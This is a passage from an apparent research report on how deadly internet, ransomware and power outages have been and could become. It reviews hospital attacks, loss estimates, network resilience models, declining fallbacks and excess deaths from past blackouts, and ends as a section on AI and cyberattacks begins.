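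The study did not measure deaths, so it is not evidence for or against the view that the outage was harmless. The estimate of 42 to 67 deaths is about 0.26 to 0.41 per attacked hospital. If we guess that the much shorter CrowdStrike outage did a tenth as much harm per hospital, 759 hospitals would have had roughly 20 to 31 extra deaths among Medicare patients. About 8,400 Americans die on an average day, so by the same reasoning as for Canada, a one-day toll below about 180 would not show in the national count, and these deaths could have gone unseen.

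Some direct evidence on deaths comes from WannaCry, which infected computers at dozens of English hospital trusts in May 2017. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues analyzed national hospital records in a 2019 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. They found that infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients than expected during the attack week, with planned admissions falling more than emergency ones. They found no rise in deaths, but called mortality a crude measure of harm. For example, it misses a cancer diagnosed late because of a cancelled appointment. The infected trusts would normally have hundreds of deaths in a week, so a few dozen more could also be hard to distinguish from chance.

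WannaCry is therefore good evidence against a large number of immediate deaths. It doesn't contradict the American study, because that study would have missed most of the effect it found if it had examined attacks one at a time.

### Individual deaths

In September 2020, ransomware disabled systems at University Hospital Düsseldorf. An ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman with a damaged aorta had to go to Wuppertal, about 30 kilometres away, which delayed her treatment by about an hour. She died, and news reports around the world described her as possibly the first person killed by ransomware. Prosecutors investigated whether they could charge the attackers with negligent homicide, but dropped that part of the case after concluding she was so ill that she would probably have died anyway.

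On the evidence prosecutors gathered, the Düsseldorf case shouldn't count as a death from a cyberattack, though it is often still described as one. Their conclusion doesn't mean the delay did no harm, because a criminal case needs much stronger proof of causation than a statistical estimate does. An hour's delay might have reduced the patient's chance of survival by a few percentage points. If 50 patients each lose two percentage points, one additional death is expected, but investigators who examined each case separately would conclude every time that the patient would probably have died anyway.

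A later British case has stronger evidence. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Hospitals postponed thousands of appointments and operations. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack, and that its safety investigation had found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. The public learned of the attack's role in this death only because the trust had investigated.

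Michigan Public also mentions a disputed case from Mobile, Alabama. A baby born at a hospital there during a 2019 ransomware attack had the umbilical cord around her neck and died nine months later. Her mother sued, arguing that staff had missed warning signs because the attack had disabled the display of the baby's heart rate at the nurses' station. The hospital denied wrongdoing. Lawsuits like this give hospitals a reason not to volunteer that an outage harmed someone, which is one way counts of attributed deaths end up too low.

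### What a low death toll means

The death toll from large internet outages is low compared with the number of people who lose service. The Rogers and CrowdStrike failures each disrupted services for millions of people, but investigators have linked few deaths to failures of this kind. Most people who lose the internet for a day lose money, time or contact with friends, and these losses are unlikely to be fatal.

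The true number of deaths is almost certainly higher than the official one. The statistical estimate for American ransomware attacks is in the dozens, but no more than five individual cases have become public, so the official count could plausibly be too low by a factor of ten or more. Undercounting still couldn't hide a disaster of the second level of severity, because tens of thousands of extra deaths in a single day would be unmistakable in any country's statistics, and doctors and undertakers would notice even sooner.

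Most of the known deaths involve emergency calls or hospitals. The number of people offline is a poor guide to how deadly an outage is. In September 2025, most Optus customers could still make ordinary calls, but 455 emergency calls failed, and police linked two deaths to the failure. Facebook's 2021 outage affected billions of people, but very few of them needed Facebook to stay alive. A better measure would be the number of people who urgently need care and can't get it, multiplied by how much the delay raises their risk of dying. For nearly all the outages in the record, nobody has collected either number.

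## Why the harm has stayed small

Several protections keep network failures from killing people. Most outages end before people run out of the food and medicine they have at home, and in the meantime they find other ways to pay, call or work. Power and water systems mostly run without the internet, network traffic can often take another route, and engineers can undo most of the damage. Each of these protections fails under different conditions, so the low death tolls are reassuring only to the extent that the protections continue to hold.

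### Short outages and full cupboards

Stocks of food and medicine make short outages much safer than long ones. If a supermarket's ordering system fails for a day, a household with a week's food still eats. Deaths from hunger or missing medicine therefore stay near zero until the stocks run out. Emergency care is an exception because it can't be stored, so even a short interruption can cause deaths.

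Suppose patients collect a 30-day supply of a drug and return only when they have finished it. On any given day, their remaining supplies are spread evenly between zero and 30 days. If pharmacies stopped dispensing, about 3% of these patients would run out on the first day, 10% within three days and 23% within a week. Missing a few days of most drugs does little harm, but going without insulin can kill someone with type 1 diabetes within days.

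A stock also has to be accessible. In February 2024, ransomware shut down the systems of Change Healthcare, which handles insurance claims for a large share of American pharmacies. The pharmacies had the drugs but couldn't check patients' insurance coverage, so some patients paid full price or went without. The same problem could arise with food. The world's grain stocks equal about 110 days of consumption, but much of that grain is in China, and most of it is far from the people who would eat it.

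### Systems that run without the internet

Industrial control systems have generally been separate enough from the internet to keep working during outages. German wind turbines kept generating when the attack on Viasat cut off their remote monitoring, and Iran's power supply did not depend on the global internet access that the government had shut off.

A company can still stop a physical service because its office computers have failed. In May 2021, ransomware hit the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The attackers did not touch the equipment that pumps the fuel, but the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and many filling stations ran dry.

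### Damage that people can undo

The Colonial pipeline was working again within five days. In *How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare*, Johansmeyer (2023) contrasts it with Ukraine's Syvash wind farm, which was still out of service nine months after a missile strike, and attributes the difference to reversibility, meaning how quickly and cheaply people can undo the damage. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Syvash was in Russian-occupied territory and Colonial could call on contractors in a country at peace. Even without it, restoring a computer from a clean copy is usually easier than rebuilding a turbine.

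*Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (Johansmeyer, 2024) supports the argument with data on losses. Johansmeyer uses "catastrophe" as insurers do, and counts only cyber events that affected a significant number of victims and cost at least $800 million, after adjusting for inflation at 3% a year. The 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax doesn't qualify, because it was an attack on a single company. He found 21 qualifying events since 1998, with a total cost of $310.4 billion. Natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion from 1998 to 2021, nearly 14 times as much.

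The cyber events were not expensive, despite their wide reach. WannaCry infected computers in about 150 countries and cost $4 billion, while Hurricane Ian hit mainly Florida and the Carolinas and cost around $100 billion. Johansmeyer argues that storms cost more because they break things that crews must replace one at a time. Hurricane Ida, for example, wrecked 5,261 transformers, about 26,000 stretches of power line and over 22,000 poles. With software, one corrected file can often repair thousands of machines. He thinks this has capped the cost of cyber events, and he doubts that governments need to rush to support cyber insurers. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) extends the argument to blackouts.

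The gap has grown since then. *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* (Johansmeyer, 2025) adds four events from 2023 and 2024, including CrowdStrike and Change Healthcare, at a combined cost of $8 billion to $10 billion. Natural disasters cost $598 billion in those two years, or 60 to 75 times as much. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) has a revised list of 24 events, whose costs add up to about $356 billion in 2025 dollars, slightly more than the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024 alone.

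### What the loss figures can't settle

The economic cost of a disaster is a poor guide to how many people it kills. Hurricane Andrew killed 44 people by Johansmeyer's count and would cost the economy close to $300 billion if it happened today. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti killed at least 100,000 people and caused about $8 billion of damage. SoBig, an email worm from 2003, is the most expensive event on the cyber list at $73 billion, and nobody seems to have linked a death to it.

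The inclusion rules also leave out some of the most relevant cases. The Optus failure of September 2025 is excluded because it involved one company and probably cost far less than $800 million. The attacks on Kyivstar and Ukraine's grid are missing too. It makes sense to leave such events out of a dataset built for insurers, but they are closer to what could kill people than a flood of infected emails is.

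Many of the estimates are weak, as Johansmeyer acknowledges. Events from 1998 to 2004 account for 82% of the total. Published figures for the MyDoom worm of 2004 range from $4 billion to $38.5 billion, and he chose $38 billion. Several of the largest numbers come from Mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear, and others come from lists of famous viruses on company blogs. He describes his figure for one 1998 virus as "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". The papers also contain smaller inconsistencies. *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* gives both $5.7 billion and $8 billion to $10 billion for the same four events, and a summary table in *Rewriting History* adds up to $378 billion instead of $356 billion.

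These problems probably don't overturn the main comparison. Even if cyber events had cost three times Johansmeyer's total, they would have cost only about a quarter as much as natural disasters. The weak estimates matter more for his claim that losses have fallen sharply since 2007. He calls the early figures "debatable" in *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026), and if they are too high, losses have fallen less than he claims.

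Past losses probably don't set a limit on future ones. If future events come from the same distribution as the 24 on the list, the next one has a 1 in 25 chance of being the most expensive yet, and there is an even chance that at least one of the next 24 will set a record. How far it would exceed the old record depends on the rarest events, and 24 cases provide little information about those. The calculation also assumes that attackers don't become more capable or more destructive. Hurricane Andrew bankrupted 11 insurers even though the industry had decades of data on hurricanes.

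Restoring systems from a backup can't undo deaths. Control Global's *A critical look at the CSIS Report "Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe"* responds to a Washington think tank's view that cyber catastrophes are practically impossible. It lists industrial accidents that someone could have caused deliberately, including the Texas City refinery explosion of 2005, which killed 15 people, and the San Bruno gas pipeline explosion of 2010, which killed eight. But these accidents were local, and someone who wanted to kill tens of thousands this way would need to cause a great many such events or find a much more dangerous target.

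### Random failures and chosen targets

In 2000, *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, by the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási, gave a mathematical explanation for the internet's ability to route around damage. It treated the internet as points joined by links, in which most points have a few links and a small number of hubs have very many. On a map of 6,209 autonomous systems, deleting 2.5% of the systems at random did not change the average shortest path between the others. Deleting the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it, and the map broke into fragments when about 3% of the most-linked systems were gone.

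Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, calculated how much random damage a network can take. Imagine following a link to whatever point is at the other end. You can go further only if that point has a second link. A large connected cluster therefore survives only if the points you reach in this way have more than two links on average. If *k* is a point's number of links, this average is

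κ = (mean of *k*²) / (mean of *k*)

The squares appear because a point with ten times as many links is ten times as likely to be at the end of the one you follow. Random deletions lower κ, and the network falls apart when the share of deleted points reaches the percolation threshold:

*p* = 1 − 1 / (κ − 1)

Here κ is the value before the damage. Cohen and colleagues assumed that the number of points with *k* links is proportional to 1/*k*^2.5, then a common estimate for the internet. With a million points, κ is about 100 and the threshold is about 99%. In a network with no large hubs, where each point has four randomly placed links on average, κ is 5 and the threshold is 75%. Hubs raise the threshold because random deletions mostly hit points with few links, and the surviving hubs keep the rest connected.

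An attacker can delete the hubs first. *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, by Cohen, Erez and colleagues, adapts the formula to this case. For a large network with the same distribution of links, the adapted formula gives a threshold of about 5.6%.

A network that has lost 98% of its points may still count as connected, even though nearly all of its users are offline, and the model does not test whether the surviving links have enough capacity. Reaching the threshold for targeted attacks would also be hard. If 3% were still the right figure, an attacker would have to disable about 2,300 of today's 77,900 autonomous systems at once, including those of many of the best-defended companies in the world.

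Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, raised the more basic objection that the physical network of routers doesn't have hubs in the middle. A router can handle many slow connections or a few fast ones, and long-distance cables are expensive. Engineers therefore build the core from routers with a few very fast links, and put the routers with many links at the edge, where they gather traffic from homes and offices. If one of these edge routers fails, only the users connected through it are cut off.

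Doyle and colleagues showed how much the arrangement matters by comparing networks whose routers had identical numbers of links but different layouts. The network with central hubs could carry less than 1% as much traffic as the one that resembled a real network, because its hubs became bottlenecks. The realistic network also kept working without its most important routers. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* similarly found, using maps of autonomous systems, that the number of links per system was not enough to determine how well a network survived.

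The objection is convincing for routers, but some autonomous systems really are hubs. Each hub is a company with equipment in many cities, so breaking a single machine can't take it offline, but a faulty command can, as happened at Rogers and Optus.

Doyle and colleagues argue that the internet is most vulnerable to parts that "fail on" and keep sending harmful messages. Its protocols cope well with parts that "fail off" and disappear. Past incidents fit this account better than the idea that losing a few hubs would bring down the internet. Pakistan Telecom's false route and the Slammer worm both spread through networks that were working as designed.

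### Backups that share a weak point

Cable cuts test rerouting in practice. *EnergyNet Explained* (2025) recounts that after two cables broke in the Baltic Sea in November 2024, 20 to 30% of the internet paths that researchers measured became slightly slower and most of the others were unaffected. But the damage depends heavily on which cables fail. *Bitcoin Under Stress* (2026) estimates that Bitcoin's network would break up if 72 to 92% of undersea cables failed at random, or if an attacker cut the 20% that lie on the most routes.

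Backup routes may also be less independent than they look. In *Disjoint in Name Only*, Sahoo and Acharya (2026) checked public records for 47 network operators and found that 18 had equipment on the same campus in Marseille. They also examined 68 undersea cable systems on twelve intercontinental routes. Depending on the route, between 31 and 100% of the possible pairs came ashore in the same coastal zone, defined as 25 kilometres in radius. One anchor wouldn't necessarily cut both cables in such a pair, but ten of the eleven pairs known to have been damaged together in 2024 did share a zone.

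Customers may be unable to find such overlaps because network companies keep their cable maps private. They may also be unable to find overlaps in software. A business might pay two content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to users, so that one can take over if the other fails. *The Internet Runs on Names* (2026) points out that both may depend on the same cloud provider for storage or logins, in which case they would fail together.

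### Are the fallbacks disappearing?

Britain is due to close its most independent phone network, the analogue one, by January 2027. An analogue landline draws power from the telephone exchange, so a simple corded phone works even when the house has no electricity. A digital landline needs power at home and uses the household's broadband, so one fault can now take out both the phone and the internet. Euronews' *One million UK customers at risk* (2026) reports that a million lines still had not moved in early November, and that the equipment at risk includes alarms and card machines. It also reports that the European Union wants to retire its copper networks by 2035.

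People with telecare, such as a pendant alarm that calls for help after a fall, are most at risk. *Telecare and the digital switchover* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) gives housing providers guidance on protecting them. The telecoms minister, Ian Murray, has asked phone companies for assurances about vulnerable customers (Telecompaper, *UK telecoms minister calls on operators to ensure safe PSTN shutdown*, 2026). Openreach, which runs most of the country's lines, is also testing an emergency voice service (Jackson, *Openreach Pilot Emergency UK Phone Lines for 2027 Analogue Switch-Off*, 2026). British rules already require phone companies to give customers who depend on a landline a way to call for help during a power cut, but the required minimum is only one hour.

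Keeping the old network would not preserve the old level of protection. BT, Britain's largest phone company, says the analogue equipment has become increasingly unreliable. Many recent mobile phones can send an emergency text by satellite, which provides a new fallback.

Cash use is declining as well. European Central Bank surveys found that people in the euro area used cash for 72% of purchases in shops and similar places in 2019 and 52% in 2024. In Britain, cash fell from about half of all payments to about a tenth in the decade to 2024. These figures show how often people use cash, but its usefulness as a fallback depends more on whether people have some at home and whether shops can accept it when their tills aren't working. Authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland now advise people to keep roughly €70 to €100 in cash per person for emergencies.

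Paper procedures depend on staff who know how to use them. The share of American hospitals with a certified electronic records system rose from 28% in 2011 to 96% in 2021, so a growing number of doctors and nurses have never worked on paper except in a drill or an outage. Even before then, paper was only a partial substitute. Hospitals hit by ransomware switched to paper, but deaths among their patients still seem to have risen.

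Just-in-time supply, in which shops hold little stock and reorder constantly, makes food deliveries more dependent on computers. In June 2025, a cyberattack on United Natural Foods, the main distributor for the American supermarket chain Whole Foods, left gaps on shelves for much of the month. After an attack on the British grocer Co-op that spring, the company had to prioritize remote islands where it was the main food shop. Most customers in both cases could go to a competitor, but they couldn't if an attack hit several distributors at once. Some governments keep reserves for such emergencies. Switzerland, for example, requires companies to store three to four months' supply of staples such as sugar, rice and cooking oil.

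The trend is therefore mixed, but the declining fallbacks have something in common. Analogue phones, cash, paper and full storerooms all work without the systems they replace, while many of their successors need electricity, a data connection or both. That matters little in an outage of a few hours. It would matter much more in one that lasted for weeks, as the conditions that would defeat each protection make clear:

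| Protection | What would defeat it | Closest past example |
|---|---|---|
| Short duration | An attacker who undoes each repair, or damage at more sites than crews can reach | Kyivstar took eight days to recover fully |
| Alternative routes | The loss of several paths that share a building, coast or software fault, with too little capacity on the rest | Four cables broke off Côte d'Ivoire in March 2024 |
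| Fallbacks | A failure that also disables the substitute, or staff and customers who can't use it in time | Only 66 Optus callers reached the emergency number through another network |
| Stocks of food and medicine | An outage that outlasts them, or a loss of transport and payments that keeps people from reaching them | Tigray, where a blockade also kept supplies out |
| Separate control systems | A direct attack on the controls, or a company that halts its service because its office computers are down | Ukraine's grid in 2015 and Colonial Pipeline in 2021 |
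| Reversibility | The destruction of equipment that takes months to replace, or of every clean copy of the data | Maersk recovered its user accounts from one surviving copy in Ghana |

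## Longer failures: the evidence from power cuts

A long power cut would remove several of these protections at once. Running water, refrigeration and clinics keep working during an internet outage, but a blackout cuts off the internet and, before long, most of these services too. Losing electricity is therefore the most likely way for an infrastructure failure to cause mass death, and past blackouts are the best evidence of what a long failure would do.

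### What stops after hours, days and weeks

Lifts, traffic lights and most shop tills stop as soon as the power fails. New York's blackout of August 2003 also stopped the pumps that supply drinking water in buildings with more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. Home ventilators and oxygen machines run only as long as their batteries last. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* reports that 7.6% of the city's households include someone who uses electric medical equipment.

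Mobile masts typically have backup batteries that last a few hours. When Spain and Portugal lost electricity on 28 April 2025, Cloudflare saw Portuguese internet traffic halve immediately, then fall to about a tenth of its normal level within five hours as batteries ran down.

Over the next few days, stored supplies run out. Food stays safe for about four hours in a closed fridge and about two days in a full freezer. Filling stations have petrol underground but can't pump it. Hospitals and waterworks usually have generators, but these need regular diesel deliveries. One utility warned the American energy regulator that fuel depots might have no power to fill the delivery trucks, or even to open the garage doors (FERC, 2017).

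A long power cut endangers dialysis patients within days. Their kidneys have failed, so a machine cleans their blood, usually three times a week, using electricity and more than 100 litres of clean water each time. Most would die within a week or two without it. BuzzFeed News reported that during the Texas blackout of February 2021, clinics closed and patients arrived at emergency rooms struggling to breathe. Hospitals also had water problems.

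After weeks without power, food supplies and medical care become harder to maintain. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how ice storms in southern China in 2008 cut power and stopped railways, causing food shortages and higher prices in 11 provinces. Insulin keeps for only about a month at room temperature. Factories that make fuel, medicines and water-treatment chemicals also need electricity. No modern country has lost all its power for months, so there is little direct evidence about the effects of such a long outage.

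### Why a grid is hard to restart without communications

Many countries share a synchronous grid, in which all the generators turn in step. The countries can use each other's spare capacity, but a failure can spread through the whole grid. In July 2012, one overloaded line started a collapse that affected more than 400 million people in India. Abdu Jyothi (2023), in *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience*, mapped 43 synchronous grids and found that nearly 65% of the internet's public components, such as routers and exchange points, were in fewer than ten of them.

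Amazon's cloud had 87 "availability zones", which are meant to fail independently, but after accounting for shared power grids, Abdu Jyothi counted only 19 that were isolated from one another. Data centres have generators, so losing a grid for an afternoon wouldn't disable all the zones that depend on it, but sharing a grid matters more when generator fuel runs short.

The grid depends on communications most when it has to restart. Large power stations need electricity for their pumps and fans before they can generate any. To restart a grid that has lost all power, engineers need a black start unit, which Power Magazine describes as a generator that can start without support from the grid. A black start then proceeds in stages:

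1. Staff start the unit, often a hydroelectric or small gas plant.
2. Operators send its power along a chosen line to a larger power station, which starts in turn.
3. They connect customers in small blocks, because supply and demand have to match from second to second.
4. They build several of these separate "islands", bring them into step and join them together.

A simplified example shows why restarting a grid takes so long. Suppose operators have 100 megawatts running and add demand in steps of 5% of the current load, a common limit. Reaching 10,000 megawatts, roughly Portugal's peak demand, takes 95 steps. At five minutes a step, that is about eight hours. If each step takes fifteen minutes because operators have to phone a crew and wait for a reading, the total is about a day. Real operators save time by restarting several separate sections of the grid at once, but the batteries that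 run a substation's equipment typically last only about eight hours.

Partly because of the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, FERC asked eight utilities how they would restore power without their control-room software. All eight expected to manage, but more slowly and with many more people. Crews would drive to substations and report voltages by phone or radio, while control-room staff tracked the grid with coloured pins on paper diagrams.

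Voice links would therefore become essential. The utilities had their own backup radio systems, but they expected public mobile networks to be overloaded and worried about satellite capacity. If hackers had caused the blackout, the utilities might also keep the islands separate for longer, so that a second attack couldn't bring down everything again.

These answers are encouraging, but they are only what eight volunteers expected, and FERC didn't test them in a real blackout. Galloway (2018) told the US Senate in *Blackstart/Other Restoration Considerations* that the grid's chain of command would work in an extreme event if communications were good enough.

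A restart can fail even without an attack. In October 2024, Cuba's grid collapsed four times in about two days as engineers tried to revive it. Spain's restart in 2025 was easier because the country could import electricity through its links with France and Morocco. Parts of northern Spain and Andalusia, the regions nearest those links, were among the first to get power back (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026, *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*).

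### How many people blackouts have killed

The Iberian blackout lasted about ten hours, in mild weather. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal, and two research teams looked for more. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a 95% range from 35 fewer deaths than normal to 330 more. Eleven of the 162 comparison days had a larger three-day excess, so ordinary variation could explain the result.

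After allowing for temperature and regional differences, Konstantinoudis and Riou estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with a range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half of these deaths. But the researchers found no clear rise in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. Some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, or the three-day rise may be partly due to chance.

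The evidence from New York is stronger. On 14 August 2003, a hot day in New York, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, including the whole city. Anderson and Bell (2012) compared the city's deaths with a model built on data from 1987 to 2005, adjusting for weather and season. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%, for a total of about 90 extra deaths. Mortality stayed slightly high for the rest of August, so the blackout didn't merely bring deaths forward by a few days. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists possible reasons, including people climbing stairs, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies.

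In Texas, the main difficulty is separating deaths caused by the blackout from deaths caused by the cold. A winter storm disabled gas supplies and power stations in February 2021, and more than two-thirds of Texans lost power, for an average of 42 hours. Svitek (2022) reports a final official toll of 246 deaths, nearly two-thirds of them from hypothermia. BuzzFeed News (2021) used weekly death counts going back to 2015 to estimate 702 excess deaths in the worst week, with a range of 426 to 978. Many of the uncounted victims had heart disease or diabetes, so their death certificates often didn't mention the storm.

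Neighbouring states had the same storm without such long outages, and their deaths did not spike, which suggests that losing power made the cold much deadlier. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,174 nursing homes within Texas. In the weeks after the storm, weekly mortality was 0.13 percentage points higher than expected in homes that had lost power, water or both. The rise was 0.60 points in homes that had lost both, while the effect of losing only one was too small to distinguish from chance. The study excluded the storm week and the week after it, so it would have missed most of the immediate deaths.

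Power cuts can also kill in warm places. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found about 25% higher mortality within a week in Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma. But *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found little effect on deaths around Tokyo.

The best evidence on a long blackout comes from Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria destroyed the grid in September 2017. *Satellite-based assessment of electricity restoration efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* calls the resulting blackout the longest in American history. Households went without power for an average of 84 days, according to *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change*, and a month after the storm only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had mains power again.

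Puerto Rico's government at first counted 64 deaths. George Washington University's *GW Report Delivers Recommendations Aimed at Preparing Puerto Rico for Hurricane Season* (2018) estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the end of February 2018, and the government adopted that figure. The executive summary, which Latino Rebels reprinted, gives a range of 2,658 to 3,290. It also estimates that the population fell from 3.33 million to 3.05 million as people left. A smaller population would normally have fewer deaths, so adjusting for the decline makes the excess larger.

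*Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) compares total deaths with the previous year's and finds only 1,650 more, but it doesn't adjust for people leaving the island. A household survey gave a higher estimate of 4,645 deaths, with a range from about 800 to 8,500. A reasonable middle estimate is 2,975, but that covers the whole disaster, which also wrecked homes, roads and water supplies, so the blackout alone would have killed fewer. Deaths from heart disease, diabetes and sepsis rose, as one would expect if people lost medical care and clean water. George Washington University's *Poor and Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced a Persistent Risk of Dying* (2018) reports that the danger lasted longest in the poorest areas.

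Cuba could eventually provide evidence on repeated blackouts. Its whole grid collapsed five times between October 2024 and September 2025, and the failures continued into 2026. Between collapses, many Cubans had power for only a few hours a day. Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of the excess deaths, which would be hard to estimate because more than a million people have emigrated since 2021 and medicines and fuel are scarce. Cuban society has kept functioning, which is some evidence against the idea that a society breaks down soon after losing power.

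### Scaling up from Puerto Rico

Puerto Rico's 2,975 deaths were 0.09% of its 3.3 million people. A similar disaster that killed the same share of people would kill about 300,000 in the United States, or about 7 million worldwide. Either toll would be far worse than that of any outage in history, but the threshold for a global catastrophe is about 110 times the Puerto Rican rate.

The rate might not scale to a wider outage, because Puerto Rico had help from places that still had power. *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* (Rivera-Hernandez, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found no rise in dialysis patients' death rate after Maria. Some clinics brought in generators and water filters from the mainland, and the share of patients treated off the island nearly doubled, from about 7% to 13%. Cowan and colleagues found more deaths from end-stage kidney disease, 556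 compared with 490 a year earlier, so this help may not have protected everyone. But without it, thousands of dialysis patients would probably have died.

If the whole United States lost power, patients could not be flown to an unaffected mainland. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Texas. Cities there usually send ambulances to one another after a disaster, but this time "there was no one coming," Darrell Pile, who helps coordinate emergency care around Houston, told BuzzFeed News, because the storm had crippled the entire state.

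Another test of the extrapolation is whether the daily death rate rises as a blackout goes on. The table divides each estimate of excess deaths by the number of people without power and the time they went without it. For New York it uses 29 hours, Johansmeyer's figure for the blackout's length, though some districts got power back sooner. The Puerto Rican survey stopped counting days without power at the end of 2017, so the true average was longer than 84 days.

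| Blackout | Excess deaths | People without power | Time without power | Deaths per million people per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | 167 | 45 million | About 10 hours | About 9 |
| New York City, 2003 | 90 | 8 million | Up to 29 hours | At least 9 |
| Texas, 2021 | 702 | 20 million | 42 hours on average | About 20 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 2,975 | 3.3 million | At least 84 days on average | At most 11 |

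The figures are rough, especially for Spain, where the range is about 1.5 to 16. About 25 Americans per million die on a normal day. Puerto Rico's daily rate was similar to the rates in much shorter blackouts, so there is no sign that the rate climbed steeply over the first few months. At 11 deaths per million per day, a blackout would take about 25 years to kill a tenth of the population. To kill that many in one year, the daily rate would have to be 25 times as high. That could happen only if people began dying from something much worse than interrupted medical care, most likely a lack of water or food.

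### Whether blackouts lead to riots

A breakdown of public order could make a blackout deadlier by keeping repair crews and food lorries off the roads. Johansmeyer argues that such a breakdown is unlikely. New York had no riots during the blackouts of 1965 and 2003, and there were none during the long power cuts after several American hurricanes. He counts only 22 cases of unrest after disasters worldwide since 1970.

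New York in 1977 is the main counterexample. Power was out for 25 hours, and people looted and burned shops across the city. By one estimate, the unrest caused up to 80% of the economic damage. New York was in a financial crisis at the time, and Johansmeyer thinks existing grievances explain the difference better than the size or length of the blackout does.

His count of 22 probably understates disorder, since he includes only openly political violence, which would leave out most looting. Earlier researchers counted 176 and 225 cases. Power cuts also helped set off Cuba's protests of July 2021, the largest there in decades. Even so, the general finding seems right for blackouts of a few days. Puerto Rico went months without power and had nothing like the riots of 1977, but people there could expect food and repair crews to arrive eventually. How people would behave without that expectation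 is much less certain.

### Scenarios of a longer blackout

Researchers have also modelled blackouts larger or longer than any so far. In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge imagined hackers damaging 50 generators in the north-eastern United States. According to Insurance Journal, 93 million people lose power in this scenario, deaths rise, and the economy loses $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Power returns within a day in some areas but takes weeks in others.

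Johansmeyer considers these losses implausible. The 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion, so he doubts that a blackout affecting nearly twice as many people could cost more than 24 times as much. His comparison leaves out how long the power is off. If everyone affected in 2003 lost power for 29 hours, that blackout cost at most about $165 per person per day. At that rate, ignoring inflation, 93 million people would lose $243 billion in about 16 days. The average outage in the scenario would probably be shorter than that, so the estimate does look high, but by much less than he suggests.

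Solar storms could cause wider damage. A severe one would send electric currents through long power lines in several grids at once. Abdu Jyothi, citing a 2013 Lloyd's report, writes that large parts of the United States could be without power for one to two years. Lloyd's estimated that 20 to 40 million people were at risk of outages lasting from 16 days to two years.

The length of a blackout caused by a solar storm would depend largely on whether the storm destroyed many large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace, or only made the grid shut itself down. In March 1989, a storm caused seven failures in 57 seconds and blacked out Quebec, but most of the equipment survived and most customers had power again within about nine hours. The North American grid's reliability body concluded in 2012 that a collapse of this kind was more likely than a mass loss of transformers, but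 nobody has seen what a much stronger storm would do to a modern grid.

The most extreme scenario is a global loss of electricity lasting a year or more. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2024) estimates how this would affect harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. Farmers would lose most of their fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. In the first year, while they could still ration existing stocks, yields would fall by 15 to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, yields would be 35 to 48% below normal, with losses of up to 75% in some regions. Most African countries would lose less, because their farmers use less of these supplies.

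Even the larger fall would not necessarily starve half the world. People eat less than half of the world's cereals directly, and farm animals eat about a third. If grain were no longer used for animal feed or fuel, the remaining harvest could in principle cover roughly what people now eat directly, though it would not replace the lost meat and milk. The harder problem would be moving grain to cities without working pumps, refineries or payments. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a research group that includes several of these researchers, has suggested preparing backup radio networks and vehicles that run on gas from wood.

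If distribution failed in many countries, hunger and dirty water could plausibly kill a tenth of humanity. None of the blackouts in the table came close to that. A global catastrophe would require most of the large grids to fail at about the same time and stay down for months. The world has dozens of separate synchronous grids, so even if a whole continent lost power, other regions could still send food, transformers and engineers.

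## What AI changes for attackers, defenders and operators

Hackers have never caused a blackout that lasted more than a few hours, let alone brought down most of the world's large grids. AI would raise the risk of a catastrophe if it removed whatever has been stopping them. It could also help defenders fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and change how often operators accidentally break their own networks.

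### Why cyberattacks have stayed small

Governments have used cyber weapons almost entirely for limited, tactical purposes, despite decades of predictions of devastating cyberattacks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND by a former head of cyber policy at the Pentagon, gives three reasons why.

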